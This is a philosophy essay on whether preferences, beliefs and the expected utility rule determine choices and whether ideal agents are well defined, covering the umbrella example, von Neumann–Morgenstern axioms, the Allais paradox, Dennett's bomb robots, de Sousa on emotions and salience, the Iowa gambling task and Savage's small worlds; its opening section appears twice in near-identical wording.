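# Whether preferences and rational rules settle what to do, and whether ideal agents are well defined

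## What it takes for preferences and a rule to settle a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians in the field use some version of the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, roughly the act whose outcomes are best on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard but controversial view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what it chooses.

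The controversy affects more than single choices, because people who write about rationality often appeal to "the ideal agent" or "a perfect utility maximiser". These phrases pick out one pattern of behaviour only if preferences, beliefs and a rule leave nothing important open. Breaking a small decision into its parts helps show how they might leave something open.

### A walk and an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The *acts* are the walker's options, taking the umbrella or leaving it. The *states* are the facts outside the walker's control that affect the result, here whether it rains. The *outcomes* are the results the walker cares about. The numbers in the table are utilities, which represent how the walker ranks the outcomes.

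| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. This walker likes being dry and free best, being dry but encumbered next, and being wet least. Those are preferences between sure outcomes, but the walker has to choose between acts, and one of the acts is a gamble. Something has to carry the ranking of outcomes over to the acts. That is the job of a *decision rule*, a procedure that takes preferences, beliefs and options and returns the permitted acts. For the expected utility rule, multiply the utility of the act's outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

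EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it.

If the utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the advice would flip. The middle outcome is halfway from worst to best in the original set, but only a third of the way in the new one. Leaving the umbrella gives a 40% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so taking it scores higher if the middle outcome is more than 40% of the way up. The order of the outcomes does not determine whether it is.

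### Forty pounds or a coin toss

Similarly, preferring more money to less does not settle whether to take £40 for sure or an even chance of £100 or nothing. If a person's utility equals the number of pounds, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 to 40. If it equals the square root of the number of pounds, the sure £40 does, 6.3 to 5. Both functions rank all sums of money in the same order, but a person with the first would turn down any sure sum below £50 in favour of the gamble, while a person with the second would accept any sure sum above £25.

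Using the square root is reasonable. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. His example was a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and otherwise nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for the ticket can make sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, although both prefer more ducats to fewer.

In the early twentieth century some economists, Vilfredo Pareto among them, doubted that there was anything to know about a person's preferences beyond their order. If you choose tea over coffee, we learn that you prefer tea, but it is unclear what could make your utility for tea 3 rather than 100. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that if only the order is real, then which act maximises expected utility will often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, and the rule to maximise expected utility is indefensible.

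Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Both use preferences between gambles as well as between sure things. If £0 has utility 0 and £100 has utility 1, then the utility of £40 is the chance of winning £100, with nothing otherwise, that the person finds exactly as good as £40 for certain. That chance is 40% for the person whose utility is the number of pounds, and about 63% for the person whose utility is the square root of that number. The coin toss offers a 50% chance, so the first person prefers the toss and the second prefers the £40.

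### The four axioms

The method works only if preferences between gambles fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what this takes. They considered *lotteries*, meaning sets of prizes with known probabilities, where a prize may itself be a lottery, and they assumed that only the overall chances of the final prizes matter. In words, their axioms are:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or finds them equally good.
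- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A, with C otherwise. This holds whatever C is.

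Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over the outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. If u is one such function, the others all have the form a × u + b, with a positive, so they differ only in scale and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Changing the scale or the zero point never changes which lottery ranks higher. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that the ratios between differences in utility are the same across all these functions. The umbrella example lacked those ratios. Going from pounds to the square root of pounds changes them, so the two functions describe people with different preferences.

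All four axioms have critics. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent who breaks it will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but doesn't require a judgement on every pair of options. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps can be filled without breaking the other axioms, but there are usually several ways to fill them, and each gives a different utility function. Against continuity, many people say they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

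The problem with independence is more instructive here. It comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and you face two choices. In the first, you can have $2,400 whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. In the second, you can have $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, or nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing either way. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. But the two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option you pick. The combination therefore violates independence, and no utility function represents it.

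Yet these people know what to choose in both cases. A complete ranking of gambles can settle a choice between two of them even when it violates independence. If the ranking also satisfies the axioms, a single set of numbers and a single formula can represent all of it.

### Two meanings of "fixed preferences"

When someone says that an agent has fixed preferences, they may mean that it has a fixed ranking of sure outcomes, which leaves open whether to take £40 or the coin toss. Or they may mean that it has a fixed ranking of all gambles, which settles the choice, but rather trivially, because the answer was one of the preferences we gave the agent at the start. I suspect much of the disagreement about whether preferences settle choices comes from people switching between these two meanings.

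## What it takes for preferences and a rule to settle a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians in the field use some version of the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the act whose outcomes are best on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what it chooses, though this is controversial.

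The dispute over whether preferences and a rule settle a choice also affects whether ideal agents are well defined. People who write about rationality often appeal to "the ideal agent" or "a perfect utility maximiser". These phrases describe one pattern of behaviour only if preferences, beliefs and a rule settle everything important about what the agent does.

### A walk and an umbrella

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone about to go on a long walk has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. The *acts* are the walker's options, to take the umbrella or leave it. The *states* are the facts outside the walker's control that affect the result, in this case whether it rains. The *outcomes* are the results the walker cares about. The numbers in the table are utilities, which represent how the walker ranks the outcomes.

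| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. This walker likes being dry and free best, being dry but encumbered next, and being wet least. Those are preferences between sure outcomes, but the walker has to choose between acts, and one of the acts is a gamble. Something has to carry the ranking of outcomes over to the acts. That is the job of a *decision rule*, a procedure that takes preferences, beliefs and options and returns the permitted acts. For the expected utility rule, multiply the utility of the act's outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

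EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it.

The order of the outcomes alone doesn't settle whether to take the umbrella. Utilities of 2, 4 and 8 rank the outcomes the same way as 0, 5 and 10, but taking the umbrella then scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the rule now favors leaving it. The result changes because the middle outcome is halfway up from worst to best with 0, 5 and 10, but only a third of the way up with 2, 4 and 8. Leaving the umbrella gives a 40% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so taking it scores higher if the middle outcome is more than 40% of the way up.

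### Forty pounds or a coin toss

The same thing happens with money. Suppose a person who prefers more money to less can have £40 for sure, or an even chance of £100 or nothing. If the person's utility is the number of pounds, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 against 40. If it is the square root of the number of pounds, the sure sum has the higher expected utility, 6.3 against 5. Both functions rank every sum of money in the same order. Yet with the first, the person would choose the gamble over any sure sum below £50, and with the second, only over sure sums below £25.

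The square root fits Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 argument that each extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. His example was a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and otherwise nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for the ticket can make sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, although both prefer more ducats to fewer.

In the early twentieth century some economists, including Vilfredo Pareto, doubted that there was anything to know about a person's preferences beyond their order. If someone chooses tea over coffee, an observer learns that they prefer tea, but it is unclear what could make their utility for tea 3 rather than 100. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that if only the order is real, which act maximises expected utility will often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, and the rule to maximise it is indefensible.

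Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. They used preferences between gambles as well as between sure things. If £0 has utility 0 and £100 has utility 1, the utility of £40 is the chance of winning £100, with nothing otherwise, that the person finds exactly as good as £40 in hand. That chance is 40% for the person whose utility is the number of pounds and about 63% for the square-root person. The coin toss offers a 50% chance, so it is better than £40 for the first person and worse for the second.

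### The four axioms

The method works only if preferences between gambles fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what this takes. They considered *lotteries*, meaning sets of prizes with known probabilities, where a prize may itself be a lottery, and they assumed that only the overall chances of the final prizes matter. In words, their axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or finds them equally good.
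- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A, with C otherwise. This holds whatever C is.

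Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over the outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. If u is such a function, the others all have the form a × u + b, where a is positive, just as Celsius converts to Fahrenheit. Changing the scale or the zero point never changes which lottery ranks higher. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that the ratios between differences in utility are the same for all these functions. A bare ordering of the walker's outcomes doesn't provide those ratios. A utility function equal to pounds and one equal to the square root of pounds have different ratios, so they describe people with different preferences.

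The axioms have critics. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent who breaks it will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own lights. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but doesn't require a judgement on every pair. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps can be filled without breaking the other axioms. However, the gaps can usually be filled in several ways, which can give different utility functions. Against continuity, many people say that they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

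The problem with independence, which comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, is more instructive here. One version uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, a person can take $2,400 whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people choose the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the $2,500 option in the second. The two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. The combination therefore violates independence, and no utility function represents it.

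These people still know what to choose in both cases. A ranking of gambles can settle a choice between two gambles even when the ranking violates independence. If a ranking satisfies the axioms, a single set of numbers and a single formula capture the whole ranking.

### Two meanings of "fixed preferences"

When someone says that an agent has fixed preferences, they may mean a fixed ranking of sure outcomes or a fixed ranking of all gambles. A ranking of sure outcomes doesn't settle the choice between £40 and the coin toss. A ranking of all gambles does, but trivially, because it already includes a preference between the two. Much of the dispute over whether preferences settle choices depends on which kind of ranking each side has in mind.

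*Constructivists* hold that utilities are only a convenient way of representing preferences. Thoma points out that, on this view, an agent that satisfies the axioms maximises expected utility just by acting on the preferences between acts that it already has, while an agent that violates them has no utility function to maximise. So constructivists usually read the rule as advice to have coherent preferences. *Realists* think that the strength of a desire is a psychological fact that doesn't depend on preferences between gambles. For them, the rule leads from strengths of desire to a choice, but they need an argument that maximising the average is the right way to get there.

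The richer kind of preference is also a lot to ask for. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, but the weather does not. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, but his method requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. That includes an "act" that leaves the walker wet whether or not it rains and, in Thoma's example, one that brings great happiness even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow. Nobody has worked out such a ranking. A philosopher can stipulate that an ideal agent has one, but the stipulation then contains the answers that the rule was supposed to provide.

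### Four ways a choice can stay open

A choice is *underdetermined* when preferences, beliefs and the decision rule do not leave exactly one permitted act. This can happen in four ways.

The rule may permit several acts. If the chance of rain is 50% and the utilities are those in the table, taking the umbrella and leaving it both score 5, and the rule allows either. Several options can also be permitted when the agent has not ranked them against each other. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) uses a definition that covers both cases, under which a rational agent may choose any option as long as it prefers no other option on the menu to that one.

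Preferences and a rule may also rule out every act. Suppose a person can name any whole number and receive that many pounds. Whatever number they name, a larger one would have been better. This cannot happen with a finite menu and transitive preferences, because at least one option is always unbeaten. Without transitivity, it can happen with only three options. If an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, then whichever option they choose, there is another they prefer.

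Sometimes the answer depends on an input that nobody has specified. With the utilities in the table, the walker should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 50% and leave it if the chance is below. A walker with no opinion about the weather gets no answer. The decision rule is also an input, since expected utility has rivals, and so is the table. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) point out in *Constructive Decision Theory* that real choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", do not come with a list of states and outcomes, so the decision maker has to construct one. They discuss a 1982 experiment on lung cancer treatments in which 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when the experimenters gave the results as numbers of survivors, and 44% did when the same results were given as numbers of deaths. An agent with perfect logic would see that 90 survivors out of 100 and 10 deaths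 out of 100 are the same result, so the wording would not affect its choice. It is less obvious that logic could also determine which circumstances belong in the table.

Finally, the answer may depend on what other people do. Suppose two friends are going for a walk, and one umbrella is big enough for both. Each would prefer that the other carry it, but would rather carry it than get wet. Each should bring an umbrella if the other doesn't, and the other faces the same choice. Economists extend the theory of rational choice to such situations by assuming that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge among them. Sugden (1991) called it an open question whether the theory has a consistent foundation.

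### Permission and prediction

An agent's choice can be predictable even when their preferences and the rule don't settle it. Someone who is indifferent between two cups of tea may always take the one on the left. Their friends can predict this with complete confidence, though taking the one on the right would be just as rational. An agent can also be unpredictable without being at fault, as when a person settles ties by tossing a coin.

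Researchers who measure rationality from behaviour have to decide whether to allow for indifference. On Ok and Tserenjigmid's measure, someone who picks from every menu at random, with equal probabilities, counts as maximally rational, because a utility maximiser who was indifferent between all the options could behave that way. An earlier measure by Apesteguia and Ballester makes no allowance for indifference and ranks the same behaviour as least rational. The first ranking is surely better if the question is what rationality permits. Someone who takes A over B may prefer A or may have picked it at random, and we could not tell which by watching their choices.

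If a philosopher argues that an agent's preferences and a rule leave two acts open, anyone who disagrees has to show that the preferences, the rule and the agent's beliefs together require one of those acts. It isn't enough to show that the agent will do one of them, or that something in its brain explains which one it does.

### What would make an ideal agent well defined

An *ideal agent* is an imagined agent that has unlimited time, memory, logical ability and willpower and meets every requirement of rationality. It avoids many of the ordinary obstacles to reaching a decision. It could even solve what Savage called a "grand world" decision problem, whose table covers every eventuality that might be relevant. The philosopher James Joyce holds that people should be trying to solve such problems, though they always fall short and use simplified versions instead.

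A description of an agent is *well defined* if it fixes one pattern of behaviour, or several that differ only in ways that don't matter. If the definition required a single pattern, any tie would make the description ill defined. For example, two ideal agents choosing between identical tins of soup might take different tins, but that doesn't make the term "ideal agent" meaningless.

Other gaps are more serious. Suppose two agents reason perfectly and share the utilities in the umbrella table, but one starts out thinking that rain is 60% likely and the other 40%. With no further evidence, the first takes the umbrella and the second leaves it. If rationality allows both starting points, then "the ideal agent with these preferences" describes two agents who behave differently about something they both care about. More computing power wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it would only let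 each agent calculate its own expected utilities more precisely. In the case of the person naming a number, no behaviour fits the description, because every available act breaks the rule.

A further problem arises if the two friends are both ideal agents with the same preferences and information, and the description fixes a single act for anyone in their position. Either both bring umbrellas, and one of them carries an umbrella needlessly, or neither does, and both get wet. If the description instead has each of them randomise independently, they will still both get wet on some rainy walks.

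## A robot with a bomb, and de Sousa's argument that logic does not fix what to consider

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key and pulls out the wagon that the battery sits on, but the bomb is on the same wagon. R1 had that fact in its memory, but when planning, it did not work out that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb too.

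So the designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. Outside the same room, R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The last model, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the door and does nothing. When the designers yell at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and then the bomb goes off again.

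R2D1 has a clear goal and makes no errors in logic, yet it never reaches a choice. The walker with the umbrella had an easier choice because the table already listed everything worth considering. Somebody had decided to include rain and leave out the umbrella's colour. Ronald de Sousa, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argued that logic does not determine what to consider, and that in people emotions do.

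### The frame problem

Dennett's robots suffer from what AI researchers call the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the name in 1969 for a fairly narrow problem. Many AI programs of the time represented the world in sentences of formal logic and made plans by deduction. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, gives the example of a program that makes a phone call. Dialling a number doesn't change the number, but this isn't a truth of logic, so the programmer has to add a sentence stating it. The programmer has to do the same for every other fact that the call doesn't change, and for every other action. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take nearly 100,000 extra sentences.

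Logicians have since solved this version, roughly by finding ways to write down the general principle that things stay as they are unless something acts on them. Philosophers are still interested in the wider question of how anything manages to think of the right facts at the right time. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magical powers can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context.

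People face this problem too, though they rarely notice. To make a midnight snack, Dennett has to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar can't also spread the mayonnaise. He also knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest. He estimates that we know trillions of such things. We act on the useful ones without having to consider the rest, and introspection doesn't reveal how.

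### De Sousa's argument

De Sousa begins *The rationality of emotions* (1979) by complaining that decision theory's schemes for assessing desires and actions leave no room for emotions except as disruptions of rational thought. In his 1987 book, *The Rationality of Emotion*, he argued that emotions do something reasoning can't do for itself, and he restated the argument briefly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion*.

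He starts from the two clearest ideas of rationality, consistency among beliefs and getting the best outcome from actions. Both are mainly standards for criticism. We can use them to show that a set of beliefs contains a contradiction, or that a person took the worse of two options. They don't give anyone a direction to start in, because the number of goals one could have at a given moment is practically infinite, there are far more possible strategies for pursuing them, and each strategy has endless consequences. Nobody could evaluate all of these, so a decision is possible only if something first rules out most of the possibilities without checking them.

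It is hard to see how reasoning could rule out irrelevant conclusions without first drawing and examining them, as R2D1 did. In a 2007 passage that Seager quotes, de Sousa called this paradoxical because "we would need to examine everything in order to know" what to ignore. Seager compares the problem to the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can search for something they wouldn't recognise.

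De Sousa concludes in the 1987 book that "No logic determines salience". Something is salient, in this sense, if it stands out to an agent and so draws its attention. Logic determines what follows from a premise, but not which premises to think about, what to notice or what to ask.

He thinks emotions do this. His example is Othello. To convince Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful, Iago directs his attention to her friendship with Cassio and to a lost handkerchief, suggests questions, and hints that there are conclusions to draw, without stating them or arguing for them. Once Othello is jealous, he finds inferences compelling that he wouldn't have thought of before on the same evidence.

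De Sousa compares this with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, even after you have measured them. Jerry Fodor explained such cases by saying that vision is *informationally encapsulated*, meaning that it can't draw on information held elsewhere in the mind. De Sousa suggests that an emotion temporarily imitates this by limiting the information a person takes into account, the inferences they draw and the options they seriously consider.

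Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, argues that emotions select information by feeling good or bad and presenting their objects as good or bad, rather than by being encapsulated. This is enough to draw us to some pieces of information over others, whether or not the emotion responds to what we believe. Encapsulation also restricts only background knowledge, and a person needs to filter incoming sights and sounds as well. It mostly protects the emotion from being overruled by beliefs. Majeed imagines an aesthete who believes in appreciating beauty wherever possible and is walking down a dark alley. Her fear makes her attend to an unfamiliar noise rather than to the lamplight on the wet pavement, whatever her beliefs about the good life. The same protection keeps a person afraid of a neighbour's dog that they know to be harmless.

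De Sousa's argument has two separable parts. The first is that logic does not fix what to consider, and the second is that emotions fill this gap. Most of the replies are about emotions.

### Emotions as a way of searching

Dylan Evans accepted much of de Sousa's picture but thought it was misleading to present it as a solution to the frame problem, since that name already covers several different problems in AI. He called the idea the *search hypothesis of emotion* instead. Ransom's *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* explains it using a tree whose first branches are the possible actions. Each action branches into its consequences, which branch into further consequences, and the tree quickly becomes too big to explore. If every step offers ten options, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans, and a machine that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years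 to check them all.

A practical searcher therefore needs a strategy for choosing which branch to explore next and a test for when a result is good enough to stop. Evans proposes that emotions provide both. You drop an option if the thought of a consequence feels bad enough, and take it if the thought feels good enough.

Ransom points out that Evans doesn't explain how emotions would provide the strategy. Perhaps the rule is to explore the most emotionally striking option first, but this requires a person to have a feeling about an option before considering where it leads. That is possible for familiar options, such as touching a hot stove, but much less so for new ones. De Sousa agrees in his encyclopedia entry that the hypothesis needs a positive account of which emotional mechanisms could provide the strategy. Hanoch (2005), in *One Theory to Fit Them All*, accepts the basics of Evans's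 analysis but doubts that a single search theory is adequate, and asks whether the theory should have been about feelings rather than emotions.

Ransom's main objection relies on Wheeler's distinction between working out which actions and consequences matter in a situation you already recognise and working out what situation you are in. An empty milk shelf matters if you are at the supermarket with money, but not if there is an earthquake or you remember that you're going on holiday tomorrow. Ransom thinks that emotions can help with the first task, alongside habits, background knowledge and rules of thumb. She denies that emotions help with the second, because what we feel about a thing usually depends on the situation. A knife is useful when you are making supper and frightening when a stranger is holding it, so you have to know which is happening before you can have the right feeling.

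Othello fits this rather well, since jealousy directs his attention once he sees his situation as one of possible betrayal, but it took Iago to make him see it that way. Still, Ransom may be too quick to say that emotions contribute nothing to recognising a situation, because a feeling can start before the recognition is complete. A vague unease can make someone look again at the man with the knife, and the second look can then change the feeling. Ransom considers a similar suggestion, about a rabbit that flees a hawk without first working out the context. She replies that such reactions are reflexes and that few things have the same emotional meaning for people in every context. That is a good reply about reflexes, but it doesn't rule out that feeling and recognition can influence each other.

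### Damasio's patients and the Iowa gambling task

The best-known evidence that people need emotions to decide comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. These patients reasoned well about means and ends, and in the laboratory they found sensible solutions to moral and social problems. But they made terrible decisions about their own lives, and sometimes couldn't decide at all. Damasio proposed that experience normally attaches bodily feelings, which he called *somatic markers*, to options. These feelings steer us away from some options and toward others before we have thought them through, and the damage prevents the patients from using them.

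Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game in Iowa to test this. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card brings a win, and some also bring a loss. The player doesn't know how the decks differ or that the game will end after 100 cards.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result of ten cards |
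|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players typically try all the decks, prefer A and B at first, and then shift to C and D. The patients kept preferring A and B.

In 1997 the same group reported a study of ten healthy players and six patients. They measured sweating on the players' skin during the game and stopped them at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and to avoid the bad decks, before they could say what was wrong with those decks. Seven of the ten could eventually explain the game, but the other three chose well anyway. None of the patients sweated in anticipation, and three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing badly. The researchers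 concluded that unconscious feelings guide people to good choices before conscious knowledge does.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. The original questions were very open, such as asking players to tell everything they knew about the game, so players might have known more than they mentioned. Maia and McClelland ran the game again with detailed questions, such as asking players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain their choices, and their answers were often better than their play. So the early good choices don't require an unconscious guide. The patients' failure also has another explanation. The bad decks start with big wins and no losses, so players have to unlearn an early preference, which this kind of damage makes difficult. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later rearranged the cards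 so that losses came up early, their patients played about as well as healthy people.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their theory never required the feelings to be unconscious. That is fair, since a person can know that a deck is bad and still need a bad feeling to avoid it. But their reply makes the gambling task weaker evidence than it first seemed.

Even at its strongest, the task would provide little evidence about de Sousa's argument, because the experimenters have already narrowed the options to four decks. No player has to work out that the colour of the table is irrelevant. The task tests how people learn the value of options on a short list, while de Sousa was asking how people narrow the list in the first place. The contrast between the patients' good answers in the laboratory and their disastrous private lives is more relevant, because in private life they have to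 narrow the options themselves. But brain damage can harm several abilities at once, so loss of emotion is only one possible cause.

AI now provides a different kind of test. When the language model GPT-3 was new, Seager used its blunders to illustrate how badly machines handled relevance. Asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it answered Queen Elizabeth. Those examples are out of date. Current AI agents can take a loosely worded request, search a large body of code or documents for the parts that bear on it, and complete work that would take a skilled person hours. They still overlook things, as people do. They learned what to attend to from huge amounts of text and practice, without anyone first having to design fear or jealousy into them.

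De Sousa could reply that whatever the training produced does the job of an emotion. But then his claim is only that an agent needs something to direct its attention, which has little to do with emotions in particular.

### An agent whose goals are already fixed

The other half of the argument, that logic does not fix what to consider, matters more for whether preferences and a rule settle what to do. De Sousa begins with the endless number of goals an agent might have, which is not a problem for an agent with fixed preferences. De Sousa had argued in 1974 that preferences may fail to rank some options. But even if the agent's preferences rank every option, including gambles, the agent still has countless possible strategies, each with countless consequences.

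However, fixed preferences also determine which consequences are relevant. Suppose R2D1 cares only about its battery surviving. The colour of the walls is irrelevant because it doesn't affect how well any plan scores, but the position of the bomb is relevant because pulling out the wagon scores well if the bomb is on the floor and badly if it is on the wagon. More exactly, a fact is irrelevant to a choice if leaving it out of the calculation would give the agent the same best acts as including everything.

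So preferences, beliefs and the expected utility rule do fix what matters, but they don't provide an easy way to find it out. De Sousa is right that logic doesn't determine what to look at first. It doesn't follow that the choice is open, since a long multiplication also has a definite answer before anyone has worked it out.

A limited agent might try to decide what to consider by applying the rule to its own thinking. It would consider a fact only if the expected benefit outweighed the time and effort of considering it. This helps in simple cases, but estimating the benefit also takes time and effort, and calculating whether to make the estimate takes more. At some point the agent has to stop without having calculated that it should.

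### What unlimited computing power would remove

Majeed finds three reasons in de Sousa's discussion why reasoning alone can't sort the relevant from the irrelevant. Checking every piece of information might take too much mental effort, or too much time, as when a mugger is waiting for an answer. Or there might be infinitely many inferences to check, so nobody could finish however long they had.

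An agent with unlimited time and computing power can ignore the effort of considering all 10²⁰ plans. It can also ignore the deadline if it thinks fast enough to finish before the bomb goes off. Dennett's story depends on that deadline. He says that a creature that could solve any problem given a million years wouldn't be intelligent at all, because we live under time pressure. That is a reasonable claim about intelligence in animals and robots, but it gives no reason to think that a problem has no answer.

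Infinity is more difficult, but it isn't always an obstacle, because one piece of reasoning can cover infinitely many cases. The largest value of 10 − (x − 3)² is 10, at x = 3, and we can work this out without trying every number. Likewise, "the bomb is on the wagon" implies "the bomb is on the wagon or the moon is square" and infinitely many similar sentences, but an agent can dismiss them all at once.

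No shortcut always works, though. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can correctly decide, for every set of premises and every conclusion in ordinary formal logic, whether the conclusion follows. This is true of even the fastest computer, provided that it has to reach each answer in a finite number of steps. So there could be facts whose relevance such a computer never establishes. Philosophers stipulate that an ideal agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it doesn't have this limitation, and none of Majeed's three reasons applies to it.

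### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage had run into a similar difficulty in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics*, where he considered the proverb that you should look before you leap. Someone who followed it to the limit would have to choose a single plan for the rest of their life, down to the smallest detail, in light of every possible state of the world. Savage thought it ridiculous to attempt this, although he also saw it as the proper extension of the idea. In practice, he said, people apply decision theory to *small worlds*, simplified problems that leave out most distinctions.

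His example of a decision table is about an omelette. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. You can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The table has two states: the sixth egg is good, or it is rotten. It leaves out whether the shop has more eggs and who is coming to lunch.

Such omissions can change the answer, as the umbrella shows. In the original table the chance of rain was 60%, taking the umbrella scored 5 and leaving it scored 4. Now suppose that half of the rain comes with a strong wind that makes the umbrella useless, so that the walker ends up both wet and encumbered, with a utility of −1. Taking the umbrella then scores

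0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2

and the walker should leave it at home. The smaller table could have produced the same advice if its entry for taking the umbrella in the rain had been 2, the average of 5 and −1. But to know that the entry should be 2, the walker would have to have thought about the wind.

This is true in general. An outcome in a small world is a gamble over everything the table leaves out, and the small table is safe if each of its numbers is the correct average for that gamble. But to check the averages, you need the bigger table you were trying to avoid. Savage admitted that he couldn't state criteria for choosing a good small world. He suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience, with no complete set of principles to discover.

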